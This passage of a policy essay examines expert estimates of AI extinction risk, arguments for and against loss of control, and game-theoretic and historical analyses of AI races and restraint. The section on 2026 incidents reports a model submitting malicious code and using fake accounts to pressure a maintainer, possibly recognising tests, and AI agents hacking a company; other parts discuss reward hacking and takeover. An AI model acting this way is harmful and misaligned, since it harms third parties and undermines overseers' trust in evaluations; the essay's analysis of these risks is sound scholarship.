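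Forecasting panels give lower figures for extinction. In a 2022 tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 about two futures: a slow one, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

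| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
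| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

The 2026 figures include deaths from deliberate misuse and leave out any loss of control that kills few people, so they measure the risk of losing control only roughly.

Researchers may also have become more willing to slow AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, but the two surveys asked different questions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put a question from the 2023 survey to 241 AI models, and nearly all the answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Because models learn from human writing,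 their answers are closer to a summary of published opinion than to an independent forecast.

Some people who work on these systems are far more worried than the median researcher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

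Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly objects that such numbers aren't based on data, but neither is LeCun's. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate how often it escapes. These figures therefore reflect how strongly people believe an argument, and the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

### Arguments for a high risk

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

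Christiano's main reason is that training may be teaching models to exploit flaws in how their work is graded. Developers reward a model when its work scores well, whether it does so by helping people or by exploiting those flaws. A model that pursued high scores for their own sake would behave well while its graders were competent and in charge, but if it became capable enough, it would have a reason to take control of the grading from them.

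Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They say that developers train these systems without understanding how they work, and that training produces goals that match what developers want only in familiar conditions. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would seek resources that people need. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive the first failure with superintelligence.

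Researchers were divided over whether AI would seek power. Grace and colleagues asked them which of eleven traits some leading systems would have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of these, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. Rendall and colleagues point out that 40% of respondents still gave it at least an even chance.

### Arguments for a low risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity transformed industry only after factories had spent decades reorganising around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in much the same way. They doubt a takeover mainly because being capable doesn't give a system power. People have to entrust it with important tasks, and they usually do so only after it has proved reliable at less important ones. They would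 therefore tend to notice a dangerously flawed system while its mistakes were still tolerable, and could add monitoring and fail-safes.

This argument is weakest in a race, because governments that fear falling behind are the most likely to hand over important tasks early. A system that could detect when people were watching might also pass its trial period and misbehave later.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes a different step, the "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Many fears of superintelligence depend on it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and that vast increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. If he is right, developers should have more time to notice and correct mistakes. Rendall and colleagues,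 who take the opposite view, count this among the best sceptical work. Coding agents already do some of the work of developing AI, but that doesn't show how far self-improvement will go. Christiano's worry about grading requires only that systems be more capable than the people checking them, which could happen without an explosion.

People disagree partly because they compare AI to different things. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes one camp that likens AI to steam and electricity, another that likens it to evolution or an unfamiliar form of intelligence, and a third that considers it overhyped and likens it to cryptocurrencies. The camps also trust different evidence. People who extrapolate from test scores expect rapid change, while people who study how organisations use AI see unreliable systems and slow adoption.

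### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

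OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated another incident, in which AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues based their point about rule-breaking AI on the reports on both incidents.

People who expect loss of control find the British case alarming because the model went ahead despite apparently recognizing that the act was harmful. More training in what counts as harm might not help. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may be safer or just better at detecting tests.

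Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. People chose those settings and could reverse them. Investigators found out what had happened and published it, much as they would after an industrial accident. The incidents count against the view that AI only does what its users intend. But they don't show whether such behaviour will become uncontrollable as systems improve, which is what the two camps disagree about.

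### Two governments, two estimates

Each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. Take the earlier worked example, with catastrophe at −9 and no concern for relative gains. Suppose one government still puts the risk at 10% for a lone racer and 12% for two, while its rival puts these risks at 2% and 3%. Each then expects the following payoffs for itself:

| | Worried government | Unworried rival |
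|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **It races alone** | 0 | 0.8 |
| **It holds back alone** | −0.9 | −0.18 |
| **Both race** | −0.64 | 0.22 |

The worried government is in the same stag hunt as before, but its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the other does. The worried government would hold back if its rival did too, but if it sees that the rival will race, it races as well. If it came to think that a joint race was much more dangerous, it would drop out and leave the rival racing alone, so alarming it further wouldn't produce joint restraint.

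Both governments still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so an enforceable agreement remains possible. But the worried government would gain 1.14 from it and the rival only 0.28. The rival could therefore hold out for concessions, and each government would have a reason to appear less worried than it is.

The published estimates don't show which government is right. Some fall below the 5% threshold for restraint in this example and others above it, so a government that wants to race can find respected experts to support it. Survey answers also reflect respondents' guesses about whether governments will race, whereas a government needs to know how much its own racing would add to the risk. The 2026 panel's figures of 2% and 10% come closest to measuring this, but progress might be slow for technical reasons rather than because of restraint.

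### A small chance of an enormous loss

One reply is that governments needn't agree on the probability. Rendall and colleagues argue that when the possible harm is this great, it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if it probably isn't real. Fearon had asked how anyone could usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but this didn't make them improbable.

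The arithmetic seems to support them. If catastrophe is worth −9,999 in the worked example, a risk of one in 20,000 is enough to justify restraint when the rival is also restrained, and even LeCun's estimate of the risk might be high enough.

The same precautionary reasoning can also justify racing. A government may see a small chance that its rival will use superintelligence to dominate it forever, and consider that an enormous loss too. Suppose racing would cut the chance of domination from 6% to 2% but raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 3%. The first change is twice the size of the second, so racing is the better choice if catastrophe is less than twice as bad as domination. This remains true if both losses are a thousand times larger. The government therefore still has to estimate the probabilities and compare how bad the two outcomes are, which the precautionary argument was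 supposed to make unnecessary.

The two dangers differ, however, because extinction is final, whereas tyrannies have so far always ended. Rendall and colleagues still think it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make one last. Racing is also an unreliable way to prevent domination, because it can provoke the rival, and it may not protect democracy at home either. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

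These points favour restraint, but a government that trusts its own institutions and is certain that its rival is racing could reject most of them. Precaution is more persuasive when the danger isn't tiny. If the chance of losing control of AI is 5% or 10%, the case for restraint requires only that racing adds much of that risk and that losing the race would be less bad than losing control. It doesn't require a special principle about remote catastrophes.

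### Evidence that could narrow the range

Some of these disagreements can be tested. Thorstad's argument will look weaker if AI systems take over more of AI research and progress keeps accelerating, and stronger if each gain takes more effort than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be weaker if armies, banks and power companies gave AI wide authority before establishing that it was reliable.

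Christiano's worry is harder to test, because researchers need to know how a model behaves when it isn't treating the situation as a possible test. Reliable ways of reading a model's aims from its internal workings would help. Yudkowsky and Soares would be the hardest to reassure, since their theory is compatible with good behaviour from weaker systems.

A serious accident might bring opinions closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some panellists expected such events to prompt protective rules before anything much worse happened. But the panel thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, which both camps already expect.

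The evidence may also come too late to guide a decision. The Federation of American Scientists points out that developers may have moved on to the next model by the time evaluators have strong evidence about the current one.

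## Why governments discount their own accidents more than a rival's threat

Governments rarely wait for good evidence before acting on a rival's possible lead, but when the danger comes from their own technology, they often treat poor evidence as a reason to carry on. Both dangers arose in the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its scientists feared a German bomb, and for a time some of them also feared the bomb they were building.

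### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a group of about eight colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If the heat from each fusion caused more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. In an interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled checking the idea himself and finding it "incredibly unlikely".

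A fire dies out if it loses heat faster than it makes it, so the physicists compared the energy that fusion could supply with the energy that hot air would radiate away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately assumed nitrogen was more reactive than it was likely to be, and still found the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, until the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs far larger than any then being considered could produce such temperatures. They nevertheless called for further work, because the argument was complex and they had few experimental results.

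The "three in a million" figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe rejected any such number, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of his remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

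The episode is weaker evidence of recklessness than its fame suggests, because the scientists investigated the danger years before they had a bomb to test. But Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about the scare in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), found no evidence that they had told the country's civilian leaders about it.

The median AI researcher's 2023 estimate of 5% is more than 16,000 times Compton's supposed limit. Bethe could settle his question because physicists understood the forces between nuclei. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so they can't give officials the same assurance, and an official who wants to proceed may do so without it.

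### After the German threat had gone

According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer thought the possibility of a German bomb left them no choice but to press ahead while others worked out the risk of ignition. They were wrong about Germany, which decided at the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. American intelligence officers found convincing proof of this only in late 1944.

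Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first atomic test took place ten weeks later. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalled that some colleagues, having gone so far, wanted to see whether their calculations would work in practice. Others were thinking of the war with Japan. The Nation (2025) describes more dissent at the Chicago laboratory, where scientists who realised the race had been one-sided tried and failed to prevent the bomb's use.

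Fear of an accident didn't stop the German project either. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, remembered asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end. Heisenberg gave no final answer, and Hitler disliked the idea that the planet he ruled might become "a glowing star". But Germany gave up mainly because its scientists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war.

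### Biases that favour hawks

*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) offers a psychological explanation for misplaced fears of this kind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the foreign policy scholar Jonathan Renshon reviewed the known biases in human judgement and found that nearly all of them favour hawks, the advisers who recommend suspicion and toughness. They argue that leaders find hawkish arguments more persuasive than they should, though they don't claim that hawks are always wrong.

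The bias most relevant to judging a rival is the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, volunteers read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what each writer believed. They took the essays as evidence of the writers' views even when they knew the writers hadn't chosen which side to take. A government that makes this mistake will see a rival's new data centres as a sign of ambition, although the rival may have built them out of fear. Thinking carefully about a rival's motives doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, people who spent several minutes considering other players' motives became more suspicious of them and more confident in their mistaken judgements.

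People also overrate themselves. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. Small-business founders typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, though about a third of such businesses succeed. In experiments with dice, people bet more willingly when they rolled the dice themselves. If officials share this illusion of control, they will see a risk as smaller in a laboratory they supervise than in one abroad.

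Kahneman and Renshon present all this as hypotheses for historians to test, since most of the experiments involved no conflict and nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. In one study that did simulate a conflict, each player ran a country for six rounds. Those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to have overestimated their chances, though the effect was statistically significant only among men. Unrealistic optimism may also vary between cultures, as one study found much less of it in Japan than in Canada.

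Overconfidence can explain why a government trusts its own precautions, but an overconfident government should also expect to win the race and so fear its rival less. The attribution error explains that fear better because it concerns the rival's intentions rather than its strength.

### Enemies and accidents

People also seem to demand more protection from one another than from bad luck. In 2004, the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser offered volunteers a choice between a guaranteed 10 points and a gamble for either 15 or 8. On average, the gamble is worth more than 10 once the chance of getting 15 passes about 29%. Volunteers wanted at least a 32% or 37% chance of getting 15, depending on the version, when a random draw decided the result. When another person decided, and could profit by leaving them with 8, they wanted at least 54%.

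Later experiments haven't always reproduced this gap. But if officials feel the same way, they might accept a risk from their own engineers that they would reject from a foreign government.

The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found in 2013 that people also judge a harm to be greater if someone caused it deliberately. Their volunteers did so even when the deliberate and accidental harms were identical and the researchers paid them to be accurate. Ames and Fiske suggested that societies might therefore concentrate on deliberate harms and neglect equally damaging accidents.

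Governments can have good reasons to treat an enemy differently from an accident. An enemy that succeeds once may try again, and it will look for the weakest point in a country's defences. But this argument is weaker for loss of control than for ordinary accidents, because a misaligned AI might also look for weak points.

### Dangers without precedent

Most governments have some experience of hostile rivals, but nobody has experience of losing control of a superintelligence. In a 2004 experiment on how experience affects attention to rare events, Ralph Hertwig and three other psychologists had one group read the odds of several gambles, while another learned about the gambles by pressing buttons and seeing what came up. In one problem, participants could accept a certain loss of 3 or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who had read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with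 only 28% of those who had learned by sampling.

Part of the reason is that most people sampled each option only about seven times. The chance of never meeting a 10% event in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so nearly half of them would never see the large loss. More hopefully, people in the study who read explicit odds tended to give rare events too much weight. But officials have no agreed odds to read for AI, and Rendall and colleagues point out that people without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

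Voters can make the neglect worse. In 2009, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although each dollar spent on preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. A president who prevented an AI catastrophe might likewise gain no votes for it.

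### Faith in one's own organisation

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined whether American nuclear forces had been as safe as their commanders believed. He used the forces' history to test two theories. Optimists held that a well-run organisation can prevent serious accidents with backup systems, strict training and a willingness to learn from mistakes. Pessimists, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, held that some systems are too complicated for these measures to work, because their parts interact in unforeseen ways and one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

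Sagan found a long series of near misses in nuclear forces, which optimists would have expected to be safe because they had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence of a military base and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

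The safety system itself had caused the emergency, as Perrow's theory would predict. Backups can also be less reliable than they seem. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. If one failure in ten disables both, they fail together about once in 1,000 times.

Sagan also found that the military learned less from these incidents than it should have. To protect their careers and reputations, officers sometimes hid mistakes or blamed an individual for a fault in the system. Leaders who relied on such reports would have trusted their own organisation too much. Optimists can point out that no accident ever led to a nuclear war. Sagan thought this was partly luck, though we can't tell from the record how much luck mattered.

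### Who gains from a foreign threat

Psychology doesn't explain why one rival or technology attracts so much more attention than another. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, points to interested parties as an explanation. Rendall and colleagues cite his conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a similar argument that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

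Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes what companies stood to gain. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The defence contractor Palantir and Scale AI, which both warned about China, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

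The argument has since become routine. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the US government on AI policy mentions China more than 30 times, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar appeals to foreign competition in the submissions from Anthropic and Google.

China's plans partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into a single project, which a state-led race to AGI would probably require. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI, and a government that wanted to race in secret wouldn't announce it.

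A warning about competition with China can be true even if a company profits from it, and companies draw different conclusions from it. Anthropic has used this competition to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has used it to argue against them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also describes how policymakers' concern shifted in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI in general to what China might do with it. Lobbying may have encouraged this shift, but policymakers already had reasons to worry about China.

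Commercial interests are also a poor explanation for why governments neglect accidents, because AI companies have warned officials about loss of control as well as about China. Officials acted mainly on the warning about China.

### Security for a nation and for humanity

Nathan Sears asked why states don't remove threats to all humanity, and found an answer in how governments decide what counts as a security issue. Scholars of international relations say that leaders "securitise" an issue when they persuade others that it threatens survival and justifies extraordinary measures. When the threat is to humanity and not just one nation, they call this macrosecuritisation. Sears compared past attempts at macrosecuritisation and found that most had failed. Success required agreement among the great powers, and each tended to see a dangerous new technology first as a source of strength for itself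 or its rivals.

In June 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. An international authority would take over all dangerous atomic work, but the United States would give up its own bombs only once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. While the two sides argued, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific and Soviet scientists went on building theirs. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) concludes that states will protect humanity only if they come to see doing so as part of their own national security.

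In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall extends Sears's argument to ask why nuclear weapons have lasted. His summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, begins with the disagreement in the 1940s over international control. Leading scientists and many politicians called for it, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb, and giving it up had become very hard.

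Rendall's other explanation is that people think nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but much worse if deterrence fails. Each generation enjoys most of the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones. If deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year, a president serving four years faces a risk of about 4%, but the risk over a century is 63%. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, though most don't list it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as a distant danger that they can do nothing about.

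The same could happen with AI if each new system carried only a small risk. Rendall doubts that researchers will solve alignment all at once or that the solution will last, although many people expect the danger to end once alignment is solved. If he is right, governments could accept a series of risks that each looked tolerable without deciding to accept the combined risk.

### Whether the discount is reasonable

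Officials might reply that they are following the evidence. Rival states have a long record of spying, coercion and war, while no AI has ever escaped and overthrown a government. On this view, it would be irresponsible to weigh a speculative accident as heavily as a familiar kind of threat.

This is a good reason to take rivals seriously, but the record also includes many false alarms, such as the German bomb. Another came in the late 1950s, when American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25.

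An absence of accidents is reassuring only if accidents could have happened. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 safe flights, the chance of a crash is probably below 1% per flight. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so *n* is zero and the rule puts no upper limit on the failure rate. The safe use of weaker systems offers some reassurance, but only if stronger ones behave similarly.

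The more serious problem is that what officials fear from a rival's AI is also unprecedented, since no state has ever used AI to gain a decisive advantage. The closest parallel is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which didn't prevent the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Although evidence can justify a general wariness of China, an official who dismisses loss of control as speculative should therefore be equally sceptical about a Chinese superintelligence that rules the world.

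### When people held back

Scientists and governments have sometimes restrained themselves over dangers they created. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that a modified microbe might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

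The scientists at Asilomar had no more precedent for the catastrophe they feared than AI researchers have for theirs. But they were a small community, depended on a few public funders, had little commercial money at stake, and didn't think they were racing an enemy. They also gave up little, since their pause lasted less than a year.

US officials did take the risk of their own accidents seriously in 2014, but only after embarrassing incidents at two government laboratories. That summer, one laboratory potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers at the other found forgotten vials of smallpox. In October, the government acted on its own and stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017.

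President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons in November 1969 is a closer parallel to AI, because the United States had a powerful rival with the same technology. Nixon said that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He could stop without much risk because the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and his advisers thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, who helped run that programme and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped.

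## Why the danger would have to be common knowledge

The United States had given up its biological weapons, but that did not restrain Soviet scientists who thought it was lying. Fear of losing control of AI could fail to restrain rivals for a similar reason. Two governments may each be worried enough to hold back if the other did, yet still race because neither is sure the other is worried.

### How sure a government has to be

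Take the stag hunt from the worked example, with no concern for relative gains and a risk of catastrophe of 10% from one racer and 12% from two. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. If it does, a government gets 0.5 by holding back too and 0 by racing, so restraint is better by 0.5. If the rival races, the government gets −0.9 by holding back and −0.64 by racing, so restraint is worse by 0.26. Holding back is therefore the better choice if

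0.5*q* > 0.26(1 − *q*)

This is true once *q* passes 0.26/0.76, or about 34%, so a government could think its rival will probably race and still do better by holding back.

The required confidence rises quickly as states care more about relative gains, because beating a restrained rival becomes more attractive and losing to a racing one becomes worse. If *k* is a state's sensitivity to relative gains, the required confidence is (0.26 + 0.9*k*)/0.76.

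| Sensitivity to relative gains (*k*) | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 93% |

### Shared belief and common knowledge

Suppose both governments have a *k* of 0 and are worried, but each thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other is worried. An unworried government races whatever its rival does. Even if worried governments always held back, each government would see only a 30% chance of its rival holding back. That is just below the chance it needs to hold back itself, so both would race.

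Now suppose American spies discover that China's leaders are worried. If Washington thinks Beijing still sees only a 30% chance that the Americans are worried, it will expect Beijing to race and will race too. If Chinese spies secretly learn the same about America's leaders, Beijing can end up racing for the same reason. Both governments then race even though each knows that the other fears losing control.

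States lack common knowledge of the danger. A belief is shared if everyone holds it, but it is common knowledge only if everyone also knows that the others know it, knows that the others know this too, and so on. Unlike secret intelligence, a public announcement can create common knowledge at once, because all the listeners can see each other listening.

### The electronic mail game

Even a long exchange of private assurances may not be enough. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) imagined two players who would gain by taking a risk together, but only in certain circumstances, and only one of them learns whether those circumstances hold. If they do, the players' computers automatically exchange emails. The informed player's computer sends the first message, the other confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost.

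In an AI version of the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, one government learns whether the danger is real. If it is, joint restraint is best for both governments, and if not, each does better by racing. The original game starts with a 51% chance that there is no danger to report. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. If the other government receives no warning, it thinks there is only about a 1% chance that one was sent and lost, so it races.

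A government that sends a warning but receives no confirmation knows that one of the two messages was lost. It is slightly more likely to be the warning, at 50.25%, because a confirmation can go missing only if the warning has arrived. So the sender thinks its rival will probably race. If it needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, it races too. The rival can apply the same reasoning when its own confirmation goes unanswered, and the argument repeats at every later message, so neither government holds back however many messages get through.

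This depends on how much confidence the governments need. When *k* is 0, they need only 34%, so a sender that thinks its warning had nearly an even chance of arriving can still hold back, but it can't when *k* is 0.2. The proof also assumes that both governments reason flawlessly and that each is certain the other does. Without these assumptions, they may be able to coordinate.

*Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists when the timing is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all together. A series of two-way summits might therefore be a poor substitute for one meeting of all the AI powers.

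### Small doubts about the danger itself

Governments may also see slightly different evidence about how dangerous AI is. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied the effect of such differences by having each hunter estimate, with a small error, how many hares are in the forest. A hunter who sees a great many hares will abandon the stag. One who sees slightly fewer will suspect that another hunter saw more and is about to leave, so he leaves too. The same suspicion can then spread to hunters who see even fewer.

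Similar reasoning works in the opposite direction, starting from the point where hares are so scarce that hunting the stag is best whatever the others do. With two hunters, the two lines of reasoning meet where each would need exactly 50% confidence in the other to hunt the stag. They hunt it together if the confidence needed is lower than that and chase hares if it is higher, however small their errors are. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson prove the result for a wide range of two-player games.

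In the worked example, small doubts of this kind would lead to restraint if *k* were 0, but to a race once *k* passed about 0.13. So a concern for relative gains far too weak to create a prisoner's dilemma could still determine whether there is a race.

Van Damme and Carlsson also describe a bet that wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. They think many people would hesitate even after discussing it with the other person. A government with a *k* of 0.5 is in much the same position, since it needs 93% confidence and the bettor needs 90%.

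Cooperation is harder with more players. If every hunter must cooperate to catch the stag, two hunters will do so only when the safe option is worth less than half of a successful hunt, and five only when it is worth less than a fifth. A race among several AI powers would be similar if a single defector could make the others' restraint ineffective.

These results apply to doubts about a fact that affects everyone. Separate doubts about each player can do less harm. In the worked example with a *k* of 0, restraint could survive even if each government independently had a 60% chance of being the sort that always races, because the remaining 40% exceeds the 34% required. Disputed evidence about AI may therefore be a bigger obstacle than uncertainty about a rival's leaders.

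### Signals that cost something

A government proves little by saying it is worried, because an unworried one that wanted its rival to slow down would say the same. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, looked for signals that an untrustworthy state would not copy. His model has two rounds with different stakes. "Benign" states, like the worried government here, have stag hunt preferences, while "hostile" states, like its unworried rival, have prisoner's dilemma preferences.

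If the stakes in the first round are trivial, a hostile state will cooperate to win trust that it can exploit later. If they are very high, even a benign state won't take the risk. At stakes in between, only benign states cooperate, so cooperating shows that a state is benign. With AI, a state might send this signal by postponing one large training run and letting outsiders verify that it has done so. Kydd concluded that suitable stakes always exist, however little the two sides trust each other at first.

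In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model on 321 people, mostly students, who played for small sums of money. As Kydd predicted, signals worked best at intermediate stakes. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest.

Trust affected cooperation more than the theory predicts. When players began with only a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are only a rough guide to how governments would behave, but rivals in an AI race would probably start with little trust too.

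### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Opening up an AI programme can also show a rival how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this in a model of two states, each with a randomly assigned capability. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions slow a state down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. But here the better performer doesn't always win, and "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead improves its odds of winning.

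One model compares races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both their own and their rival's. When each state knows only its own capability, the race is never safer than when they know nothing, because a state that finds it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When both capabilities are public, the states compete less if they are far apart in capability, but both cut precautions sharply if they are close.

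In one calculation with high enmity, public information is safer than private until decisiveness reaches about 6. Capabilities in this race run from 0 to 1.44, and at that level of decisiveness a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. If any lead guarantees victory, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to complete safety. With an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 makes the leader 50% safe, and a lead of 0.09 makes it 10% safe.

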